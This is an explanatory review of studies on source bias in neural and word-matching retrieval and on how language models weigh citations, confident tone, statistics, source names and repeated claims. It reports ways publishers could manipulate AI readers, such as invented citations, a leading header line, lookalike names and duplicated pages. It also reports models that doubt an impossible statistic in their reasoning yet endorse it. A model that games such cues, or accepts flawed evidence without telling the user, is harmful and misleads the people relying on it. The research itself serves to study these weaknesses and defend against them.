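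### Correcting scores for perplexity

Wang and colleagues turned their estimate into a correction that needs no retraining:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity.

β, the estimated effect of perplexity, is usually negative, so the formula raises the scores of less predictable text. The estimate uses 128 passages and their rewrites. On one collection of web searches, the correction reduced TAS-B's bias towards machine text from −49% to −10%.

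The usual accuracy measure for such systems is *NDCG*, which is higher when the results include more relevant passages and rank them nearer the top. In 17 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, NDCG for the top three results changed by less than two points out of 100. In the other, a retriever based on BERT fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on searches about COVID-19. The correction also overshot in some cases. On SCIDOCS, ANCE had almost no preference before the correction (−2%) but favoured human text by 26% afterwards.

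### Which retrievers have the preference?

The early studies mostly tested retrievers trained on people's judgements of which passages answer which queries. These judgements usually came from MS MARCO, a large public collection. The two 2026 studies examined whether this training causes the preference for machine-written passages.

Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on 14 sets of queries, using a mix of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites. Five retrievers, including ANCE and TAS-B, were trained on relevance judgements. Another five, including BGE and E5, were general-purpose models trained on many kinds of text pairs. The last three, including Contriever, were trained without relevance judgements.

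Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, compares how much of the top five results is human-written and how much is machine-written, regardless of relevance. The result in position *i* has weight 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so the five weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which total 2.948. The measure is the human-written share of this total minus the machine-written share. It runs from −1, when all five results are machine-written, to +1, when all five are human-written.

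Take a search for kettles with a machine-written listing first, a human one second, a machine one third, and human ones fourth and fifth. The human listings have a combined weight of 0.631 + 0.431 + 0.387 = 1.448 (after rounding), and the machine listings have 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The result is

(1.448 − 1.5) / 2.948 = −0.017.

Three of the five listings are human-written, but the score is slightly negative because a machine-written listing is at the top. Swapping the top two would raise the score by 0.25, to +0.233. Starting from an even balance, the average would therefore fall to −0.10 if a machine-written passage overtook a human-written one for first place in 40% of searches.

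All five retrievers trained on relevance judgements favoured machine text on all 14 sets, with averages between −0.099 and −0.115. The other two groups had no common direction. Among the general-purpose models, BCE favoured human text on 12 sets and GTE favoured machine text on 13, so avoiding retrievers trained on relevance judgements would not guarantee neutral results. The 13 retrievers come from papers dated 2020 to 2024, and neither 2026 study tested newer ones.

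Part of the effect may come from length, because the rewrites were usually shorter than the originals and neural retrievers tend to favour short passages. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with rewrites longer than the human passages. The five retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the preference shrank, with TAS-B's average going from −0.115 to −0.043. A different model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote the longer rewrites, so length may not account for the whole change.

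### What further training changes

Something other than relevance judgements could explain the difference between the groups of retrievers, so Huang and colleagues trained the three retrievers from the last group on MS MARCO. The number of combinations of retriever and query set that leaned towards machine text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42. On MS MARCO's own queries, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012.

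Huang and colleagues describe this as a consistent shift towards machine text, but some scores moved the other way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, Contriever's score went from −0.273 to −0.004. Training seems to have replaced large preferences in both directions with a mild and fairly uniform preference for machine text.

Xion and Nejdl found a similar pattern in four retrievers. After MS MARCO training, seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured machine text at the top rank, although the training had shifted three of the eight towards human text. The paper reports relative differences, which can make small gaps look large. One retriever scored −76% on SciFact because it ranked a relevant human abstract first for 3.0% of queries and a relevant machine rewrite first for 6.7%. Before this training, both figures were above 20%, so the training had badly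 damaged the retriever's accuracy.

The retriever Contriever favoured human text by 96% after training on the human-written version of NQ320K, but favoured machine text by 50% after training on the version written by Llama 2. If developers train future retrievers on web text, and models write a growing share of that text, the preference for machine-written passages could reinforce itself.

### How non-relevant examples create the preference

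Relevance training pairs each query with a passage that people marked as relevant and one or more that the system treats as non-relevant. It then adjusts the retriever to score the relevant passage above the others. According to Huang and colleagues, this training can produce a preference for machine text in four steps.

1. The relevant passages tend to be clear, edited answers. In MS MARCO, they have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection.
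2. The non-relevant examples come from that wider and less polished collection. For the query "how long does a kettle take to boil", the relevant passage might be a tidy explanation and the non-relevant one a rambling forum post about kettles.
3. The retriever can tell these two apart by their content, but it can also do so by their polish. Since polish helps across many queries, training rewards it.
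4. Machine rewriting changes a text in the same direction, towards lower perplexity and more specific words. The rewrite therefore gains from a preference that the retriever learned from human text.

The third step has a mathematical form. For an idealised retriever, the score that training aims at is

score = content term + log(p₊ / p₋),

where p₊ is how often a style occurs among relevant examples with that content, and p₋ is how often it occurs among non-relevant ones. If 60% of the relevant examples are polished and 30% of the non-relevant ones are, every polished passage gains log 2, or about 0.69. If polish is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so polish earns nothing.

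If this is right, choosing non-relevant examples as polished as the relevant ones should weaken the preference. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT-based retrievers that differed only in their non-relevant examples. "In-batch" examples are passages that people marked as relevant to other queries, so they come from the same polished group as the relevant ones. "Hard" examples are passages from the whole collection that a search system ranks highly for the query but nobody marked as relevant. The standard mix uses both.

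| Non-relevant examples | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 (accuracy, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Standard mix | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Hard only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard, but only from passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

Hard examples differ from in-batch ones in both difficulty and polish, so the first three rows alone could mean that difficulty creates the preference. The last row is evidence against that explanation. The researchers still searched for difficult examples, but only within the polished group, and the preference was as weak as with in-batch examples.

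The averages overstate the improvement because preferences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Ignoring direction, the average size of the preference across three training runs was 0.04 to 0.05 with in-batch examples, about half the 0.09 to 0.10 with the other two mixes. Average accuracy was only 0.018 lower than with the standard mix, but the drop was larger on some sets, including one of web searches, where accuracy fell from 0.706 to 0.640.

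The two 2026 studies seem to conflict over Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on this dataset and found that it strongly favoured machine text, averaging −0.263. Xion and Nejdl's four retrievers all favoured human text after training on NQ320K. The choice of non-relevant examples might explain the difference, since Xion and Nejdl don't mention using hard non-relevant examples in training. They also tested each retriever on the collection it had trained on, so it may already have seen the human versions of some passages. Neither team tested these explanations, so it is unclear which human-written training sets produce a preference for machine text.

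### Removing the machine direction from the vectors

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference in retrievers that were already trained. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from the vector of its machine rewrite and averaged the differences. The average gives a direction, *n*, along which machine text typically differs from human text. The correction removes the part of every passage's vector *v* that lies along this direction:

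v′ = v − (v · n) n,

where *n* has length 1 and v · n is the sum of products used for scoring.

In the kettle example, the human listing was (0.7, 0.5) and the machine version was (0.7, 0.6). They differ only in the second number, so *n* is (0, 1). The correction turns both into (0.7, 0), so both now score 0.56.

The researchers estimated the direction *n* from 1,100 pairs, always leaving out the collection they were testing. The share of the original preference that remained was 13% for ANCE, 39% for RetroMAE, 53% for coCondenser, 62% for TAS-B and 68% for DRAGON. One direction cannot capture every difference between the two kinds of text, and for some passages the rewrite moved the vector the opposite way.

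On five of the query sets, about 51% of the preference remained with this method and 65% with Wang and colleagues' older perplexity correction. Most of the advantage came from one retriever, ANCE. For three of the other four, the two methods differed by less than two points.

The correction also worked on passages rewritten by a newer model, Qwen3 32B. It reduced the preference in 23 of 25 combinations, leaving 24% to 52% of it, depending on the retriever. However, the paper does not make clear whether the researchers reused the direction estimated from Llama 2's text or estimated a new one from Qwen's. Only reusing the Llama 2 direction would show that a search company can correct for one model and be protected against others.

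Huang and colleagues do not report retrieval accuracy after this correction, so it is unclear whether the method improves search overall. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because they found that the machine-minus-human direction partly coincides with the direction that separates relevant from non-relevant passages. In the kettle example, the second number helped determine how well a listing matched the query, and the correction discards it for every listing, including any that deserved a higher score because of it.

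### Word-matching search

Older search methods compare words instead of vectors, and many systems still use them. The best known is BM25, which gives a passage points for each query word it contains. Rare words add more points, and each repetition of a word adds fewer points than the last. For the query "kettle that boils fast", a listing with "boils fast" matches two words, while a listing with "boils quickly" matches only one.

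Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight collections that Llama 3 8B had rewritten. With queries written by people, all four methods tended to rank human text higher on every collection, though in one case the difference was negligible. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, this tendency weakened in every case and reversed in half of them.

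This happens because these methods favour passages whose vocabulary resembles that of the queries. People's queries share more words with human text, and rephrasing the queries moves them closer to machine text. The difference in vocabulary match correlated with the preference at 0.93 to 0.96 across the four methods. Assistants such as ChatGPT search with rewritten queries, which may remove the advantage that human-written pages have in word-matching search.

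### From paired passages to the open web

In all of these tests of source bias, each human passage competes with a rewrite of itself. On the web, a page mostly competes with pages that contain different facts and vary in how well they answer the query. A small difference in score can decide the order of two nearly identical passages, but it may not matter when one page is clearly more relevant. Commercial search engines also use signals that these experiments leave out, such as links from other sites.

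When a shop has a language model rewrite its kettle page, the new version replaces the old one, so the two never compete. The shop needs to know how many places the new page gains against rivals' unchanged pages. ΔNDSR doesn't measure this, because it measures only whether people or models wrote the top results. Even with a measurable source bias, the shop could gain nothing if its rivals' pages matched the query much better, or if language models had rewritten all of those pages too.

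## Do citations, statistics and a confident tone persuade models?

Search results may contradict each other. For example, a kettle might last for years according to one review and fail within months according to another. A model that reads both reviews and must give a single answer has to choose between them, and a citation, a precise figure or a confident tone could affect its choice.

### Web pages that disagree

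Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested this with real web pages. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and the researchers searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the 512-token passage that best matched the question. A model then read one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, and had to answer using only those two.

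A passage's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the answer the passage supports. For example, if a passage supporting "yes" is paired with each of six passages supporting "no", in both orders, and the model answers "yes" in 9 of the 12 runs, the passage's win rate is 75%.

The five models were GPT-4, Claude Instant, Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5 and WizardLM 1.2, all from 2023. For every model except GPT-4, passages more similar to the question had clearly higher win rates. The GPT-4 analysis covered only 38 passages, too few to show much either way. Readability and the number of different words were unrelated to win rate, and perplexity had a small effect that varied between models.

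The researchers then had Claude Instant edit the passages that supported the answer "yes". As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of each passage, which should change nothing important. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective had a neutral to negative effect on win rate. Win rate rose when they added a line at the top that read "The following text is about the question:", followed by the question itself. This line contains no evidence, and any publisher could easily add it.

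Some of the harm from the style edits may come from a poorer match with the question. Wan and colleagues measured the longest run of words that each edited passage shared with the question. It averaged 2.41 words when they only appended a fake author's contact details, leaving the passage itself unchanged. Rewriting in technical language lowered the average to 1.97 and rewriting in a confident tone lowered it to 2.17, while adding the line at the top raised it to 6.89. Since these models favoured passages that matched the question, the loss of relevance may have offset any benefit from the new style. This does not explain the result for references, which left the overlap nearly unchanged at 2.38.

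The rewrites also altered content. In an example from the paper, the "objective" version of a text about landline phones drops the advice to use a landline to check strange requests. A test meant to hold content fixed should avoid such losses, and a stronger editing model might have prevented them.

Wan and colleagues concluded that models overrate relevance and ignore features that people consider important. But their evidence about people comes from earlier studies of how users judge websites, and they did not have people rate these passages. They did ask the models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to which passages won.

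### Citations

Experiments on LLM judges have found more sensitivity to citations. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues found that invented citations could make judges less accurate. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues cited that result and measured the effect in six judges.

Each judge first chose the better of two answers to a question. A language model then invented a plausible source for one answer, such as a book with an author, a year and a page number, and the judge chose again. The judges ran with some randomness, so a verdict could change even if the answers didn't. Ye and colleagues therefore also had them repeat comparisons with nothing changed.

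| Judge | Flip rate after an invented citation | Flip rate on a plain repeat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% | 1.0 |

The citation test used 150 comparisons, so the 5-point difference for Claude 3.5 amounts to seven or eight verdicts and could be chance. The difference for ChatGPT is too large to be chance. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books or quotations did.

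A flip rate counts changes in both directions, including those where the judge turned against the answer with the citation, so the table alone cannot show how often a citation helped. Ye and colleagues report that judges gave the fake references as a reason for preferring an answer, but this comes from individual cases.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that adding references to a model's answers made a judge model rate them lower. The test used the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge comparing answers from a small Llama 3 model with those of a fixed rival. In one version, the researchers collected real references for 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and appended each subject's references to every answer on it. In the other, they chose five to seven references that fitted GPT-4's answer to the question and spread them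 through the text in a formal citation style.

The small model's score fell by 49% with the first method and 48% with the second. These are relative losses, so if the small model won few comparisons to begin with, few verdicts may have changed. The reason GPT-4o-mini gave for the lower mark was often that the references were unnecessary.

This result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini checked the references or doubted them, though it is sometimes useful as evidence that judges resist fake authority. Under the benchmark's instructions, the judge should value concise answers, and a list of loosely related references makes an answer longer. The same judge also penalized factual errors only lightly. When the researchers changed one important fact in each of another model's answers, that model's score fell by only 13%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that references might still work if added more precisely.

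### Expressions of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested tone by adding phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers. The researchers took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from language models' output, had GPT-4o insert them, and had people check the results. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.

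In one task, a judge received a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows how often the two Llama judges accepted GPT-4's correct and incorrect answers.

| Wording of the answer | Llama 3 8B, correct answers accepted | Llama 3 8B, wrong answers accepted | Llama 3 70B, correct answers accepted | Llama 3 70B, wrong answers accepted |
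|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% | 94.8% | 32.1% |
| Confident | 90.1% | 38.4% | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Unsure | 47.8% | 12.8% | 91.8% | 23.8% |

Both judges accepted slightly fewer answers when they contained confident phrases, whether the answers were right or wrong. Phrases of doubt lowered acceptance much more with the smaller judge, which rejected half of the correct answers containing them even though it had been given the right answer. Across both tasks in the study, most of the five judges preferred plain answers to confident ones and confident answers to unsure ones, and larger models were less affected by the phrasing.

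Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and did not show this pattern. The researchers also added expressions of doubt to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. More than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to the weaker model.

Some of the phrases are awkward enough to lower the quality of an answer, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A natural confident tone might be more persuasive, although the confident rewrites by Wan and colleagues did not help either.

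These judges had the correct answer to compare against, so they had no reason to take into account how sure the writer sounded. A model reading the open web usually doesn't have the correct answer. If one page states that a kettle is safe to descale with vinegar and another says the same but adds "I'm not sure", the doubt is some evidence that the second writer knows less, so it is sensible to give that page somewhat less weight. But careful writers also express doubt, and a model that penalises it too heavily will favour writers who leave it out.

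### Plausible methods and impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether statistics persuade models. It used newer models than the other tests did, namely Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each model acted as an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates and someone asked it for the best one. The estimates were of a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's residents with a disease.

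The researchers varied how one of the sources, an analyst, presented the same estimate, and left the other messages in the chat unchanged. The versions for customer retention were as follows.

| Version | What the analyst adds to "75% retention" |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that the figure comes from "my churn model" |
| Method | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, and a correction for comparing several customer groups |
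| Method and valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Method and impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a procedure that does not fit the question, with or without a statistic |

A 95% confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, and its width depends on the sample. For a share of 0.75 among 2,400 accounts, it extends in each direction by about

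1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400) = 0.017,

which gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval extends by only 0.0003, which would take about 8 million accounts.

The impossible figure in the advertising chat is harder to spot. The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to choose the seven regions that see the advertisements, so the method cannot produce a p-value below 1/3432, or about 0.00029. In the disease chat, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater samples and clinical cases, although measurement errors in both limit it to about 0.75.

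Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with

influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's and *c* the average of the other sources. Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%. If the model answers 60.5%, the influence is 14.5/29 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the model followed the others and 1 if it followed the analyst. The chats have no true answer, so this measures reliance, not error.

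When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a method and giving valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.445 on average. The gain ranged from 0.24 for Qwen3 to 0.67 for OLMo 3.1, and most of it came from describing the method. The added influence may be reasonable, because none of the other three explained how they had measured anything.

Unsuitable technical language had almost no effect on the estimates, which suggests that jargon alone does not persuade these models. OLMo 3.1 was a partial exception. When asked to name the most credible source, it picked the analyst with the unsuitable method 78% of the time, compared with 9% for the bare claim.

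### What the 74% figure means

The comparison that isolates the numbers is between valid and impossible statistics, since the method stays the same. Impossible statistics recovered about 74% of the influence that valid ones added beyond the method:

(impossible − method only) / (valid − method only) ≈ 0.74.

For instance, if the influence were 0.50 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics, it would be about 0.574 with impossible ones. A reader that noticed the impossible interval should have given the analyst an influence of no more than 0.50, and probably less, because an analyst who reports one may have made other mistakes.

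The six models differed in how much they discounted the impossible numbers. The influence of these numbers was at most 0.01 lower than that of valid statistics for Qwen3, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but 0.06 lower for OLMo 3.1, 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.4.

The three chats differed widely, which these averages don't show. Pradhan and Goley also measured how much the model's estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure, and used this to calculate each source's share of the total influence. Equal weighting would give the analyst a 25% share.

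| Chat and model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

For retention, where the interval is obviously absurd, the impossible statistics gave the analyst almost no extra credit with these three models, but they did not lower the analyst's share below what the method alone had earned. For disease, the impossible correlation of 0.97 earned more credit than the valid one of 0.71. The models seem to have treated a higher number as better evidence unless the problem was obvious.

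### Could the models have noticed?

In a separate test, each model acted as a statistical reviewer and saw only the analyst's claim. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. No model identified the problem with the advertising p-value more than 23% of the time, and two never did, so the models may have failed to discount it in the chat because they lacked the knowledge. The disease chat is the clearest case of models not using an ability they had. Opus 4.5 identified the flaw in 96% of reviews, but questioned the statistic in only 1.7% of its reasoning in the chat.

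The two settings differ in the task as well as the number of sources, since the model looks for problems as a reviewer but gives an estimate in the chat. Pradhan and Goley partly tested this by adding an instruction to the chat to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. For Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics then fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. The decreases were 0.15 and 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5, and 0.19 and 0.15 for GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no prompt made the models selective. That fits most of the models, but Opus 4.5 looks like a partial exception, and the wording of the task probably explains some of its gap between the two settings.

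The researchers also looked for signs of the problem in the internal activations of Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1. They used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property of the text from a model's activations. They trained the probes on one chat and tested them on another. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect accuracy. Probes for whether the method was suitable scored 0.83 on Qwen3 and 0.92 on OLMo 3.1. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56.

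When the models read the claim alone, the second kind of probe scored 0.87 and 0.88. Those scores are generous because the researchers also counted a probe as successful when its answers were consistently reversed, as they were in most of the pairs that involved the disease chat. The results are consistent with the models distinguishing suitable methods from unsuitable ones while reading the chat but not checking the numbers. They do not rule out a signal that these probes miss.

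The weakness does not seem to come from one stage of training. For an earlier version of OLMo 3, trained only on example answers, valid statistics had 0.02 more influence than impossible ones. After later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the difference was 0.05 to 0.06. Training on such problems rewards a model for reasoning from the numbers it receives, and seldom for doubting them.

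### Anchoring on a precise number

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A model's estimate could likewise move towards the analyst's figure even if the model doesn't rate the analyst as credible. Pradhan and Goley therefore stopped asking for an estimate and instead asked each model which source it would rely on most. The table shows how often each model chose the analyst when the other three sources disagreed.

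| Model | Bare claim | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 74% | 93% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Opus 4.5 | 23% | 97% | 99% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7% | 62% | 78% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 9% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 97% | 100% | 98% |

The models chose the analyst much more often when the analyst cited impossible statistics than when the analyst made a bare claim. Simple anchoring cannot explain this difference, since the models did not have to produce a number. When asked which source they trusted least, the models named the analyst with the impossible statistics at most 10% of the time.

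The check is less conclusive about the 74%, which concerns what the statistics add to the method. Only Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 chose the analyst much more often with impossible statistics than with the method alone. Three of the other models already chose the analyst more than 95% of the time with the method alone, so there was little room for an increase. Opus 4.5 chose the analyst less often with the impossible statistics, 84% of the time compared with 97%. The whole drop came from the retention chat, where its rate fell from 94% with the method alone to 52% with the impossible interval. In that chat it also named the analyst as the least trustworthy source 31% of the time. This suggests that at least one of the stronger models trusts a source less for giving an impossible figure when the problem is easy to see.

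### Questioning a statistic and endorsing it anyway

The researchers had access to the reasoning of five of the six models; the service they used did not provide GPT-5.4's. They had another model classify whether the reasoning questioned the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst.

On the retention topic, models questioned the confidence interval in between 12% (OLMo 3.1) and 29% (Sonnet 4.5) of runs. On the other two topics, no model questioned the statistic in more than 7% of runs. In the retention runs where they questioned the interval, Opus 4.5 still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 48% of the time. In one run, Opus 4.5 called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval" and gave exactly that figure as its answer.

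Endorsing the analyst after such a doubt can be reasonable, because the interval could be a typing error in otherwise sound work and the other three sources offered no method at all. A careful reader might still rely on the analyst most, but instead of copying the analyst's figure would move the estimate partway back towards the others and tell the user about the problem.

Pradhan and Goley repeated the experiment on the three Claude models and Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The impossible statistics were about as influential as the valid ones with reasoning on or off.

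### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. GPT-4o-mini had to judge which answer was better written as well as more correct, so it could reasonably mark an answer down for a needless list of references. The models in the workplace chat had to pick the most reliable of four numbers, so any sign of how someone had obtained a number was relevant.

The web experiment and the chat also differed in how much other evidence the model had. The web passages used by Wan and colleagues averaged 365 words and already contained arguments and findings, so an added reference changed little of what the model read. In the chat, each source wrote only a message or two, and only the analyst mentioned a method. A cue probably has the most effect when a model has little other evidence. A product search with ten short kettle listings may be closer to the chat than to the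 web passages.

The researchers also built the cues differently. Ye and colleagues invented a single source to match the answer it supported, which resembles what a careful writer does. Feuer and colleagues added several, some only loosely related, which is more like padding. Their measures could also make the results look more opposed than they are, because a judge that turned against an answer because of its invented reference would raise the flip rate in one study and lower the score in the other.

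The studies used different tasks and tested models several generations apart. Wan and colleagues found that references and a confident tone made little difference to models from 2023. Newer models responded strongly to a described method in a chat, but the older models were never tested on that chat, so the change could be due to the models or to the task. Testing the newer models on the original and edited web passages would separate these explanations.

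## How much does the name of the source count?

The name of a source is often evidence for a model that cannot inspect a product itself. Any page about a kettle can describe a careful test, whether or not anyone ran it, but an outlet that has published reliable tests for years is more likely to have run the test it describes.

A source's identity is harder to fake than a citation, because a respected retailer has to agree to carry a listing and has a reputation to lose. But someone can still invent an institution or register a web address that looks like a famous one. Outside sellers can also benefit from a retailer's reputation, because many large shopping sites let them list products under the site's own address.

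### Preferences among outlets, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured source preferences in 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B. In the direct test, a model chose the better of two sources, for instance the news outlet with higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it read two stories with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and chose the story that met higher standards. A source's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a model that ignored the labels would give every source about 50%.

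The larger models had stronger preferences than the smallest Llama and Qwen models, and where preferences were strong, the models' rankings of the sources largely matched. Scores varied more among news outlets than among journals or shops. Later training also affects these preferences. DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on another model's reasoning, had markedly different preferences from Meta's version, although both started from the same base model.

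Direct questions produced more extreme preferences than the indirect test, and for some models the two rankings hardly agreed. So asking an assistant which outlets it favours is a poor way to predict what it will select.

The preferences also depended on the topic. When recommending seminar readings, models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This pattern is consistent with a sensible use of reputation, since a medical journal's record is weak evidence of the quality of image recognition research.

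Most of the models ranked an outlet similarly whether they saw its name, its web address or its social media handle. The exceptions occurred when the handle looked unlike the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this reliance on how a source's name looks by using deceptive names. They tested only genuine identities, so the results do not show how often a lookalike address would work.

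A source that a model has never encountered can still come with credentials, such as its age or number of followers. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Age and follower count had less consistent effects. Some models favoured outlets with fewer followers, and describing a source as "K years old" had a different effect from giving the equivalent founding year.

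### Real news stories with swapped labels

Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups left, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, each model picked one of three articles. Most of the larger models leaned towards articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices shifted with the names, and they picked right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the apparent political preference for content may therefore be a preference for particular outlets.

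Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference. Prompts worked better when they named something to look for. In a separate test with real Amazon offers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to prioritise price. It may be easier for a model to consider a factor the prompt names than to ignore one it doesn't.

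### Conflicting facts from invented sources

Real outlets differ in politics, readership and fame, which makes it hard to say why a model prefers one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They created 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same fictional person, building, product or other entity, but they gave different, equally plausible values for one detail, such as a birth date. They attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user, then asked the model a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

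Their measure compares the model's probability for an answer with and without the source labels:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources).

Suppose a model gives the birth year 1962 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 75% when the source for 1962 is a government agency and the source for the other year is a newspaper, the model's preference for the agency over the newspaper is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for 1962.

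Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one labelled as having no source, and all leaned towards newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

The tables gave no way to tell which fact was right, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models gave it a low probability. With sources shown, that probability ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo 2 models to 55.9% for Qwen2.5 14B.

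### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against support from social media, the lowest-ranked kind of source, in three ways.

| What supports the social media version | Average change in preference, in points | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 | Government |
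| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Agreement between two users is some evidence for a claim if neither copied the other, but one user posting the same thing twice adds no evidence. Yet repetition by a single user influenced the models almost as much as agreement between two, while naming both users above one table had little effect. The models seem to have responded to how often the text appeared rather than to how many sources supported it.

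A publisher could try to exploit this by posting the same claim on several pages, though the search system might return only one of the copies. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would solve the problem in their test, but real pages repeat each other in different words. A filter that ignored who wrote the copies could also remove confirmation from independent sources.

An instruction to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore trained a model to answer the same way with and without repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original model, the *teacher*, and adjusted a second copy, the *student*, to minimise

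0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

They tried this on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, together with a prompt to consider credibility. They trained it with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, which were kinds of source it had not seen in that training.

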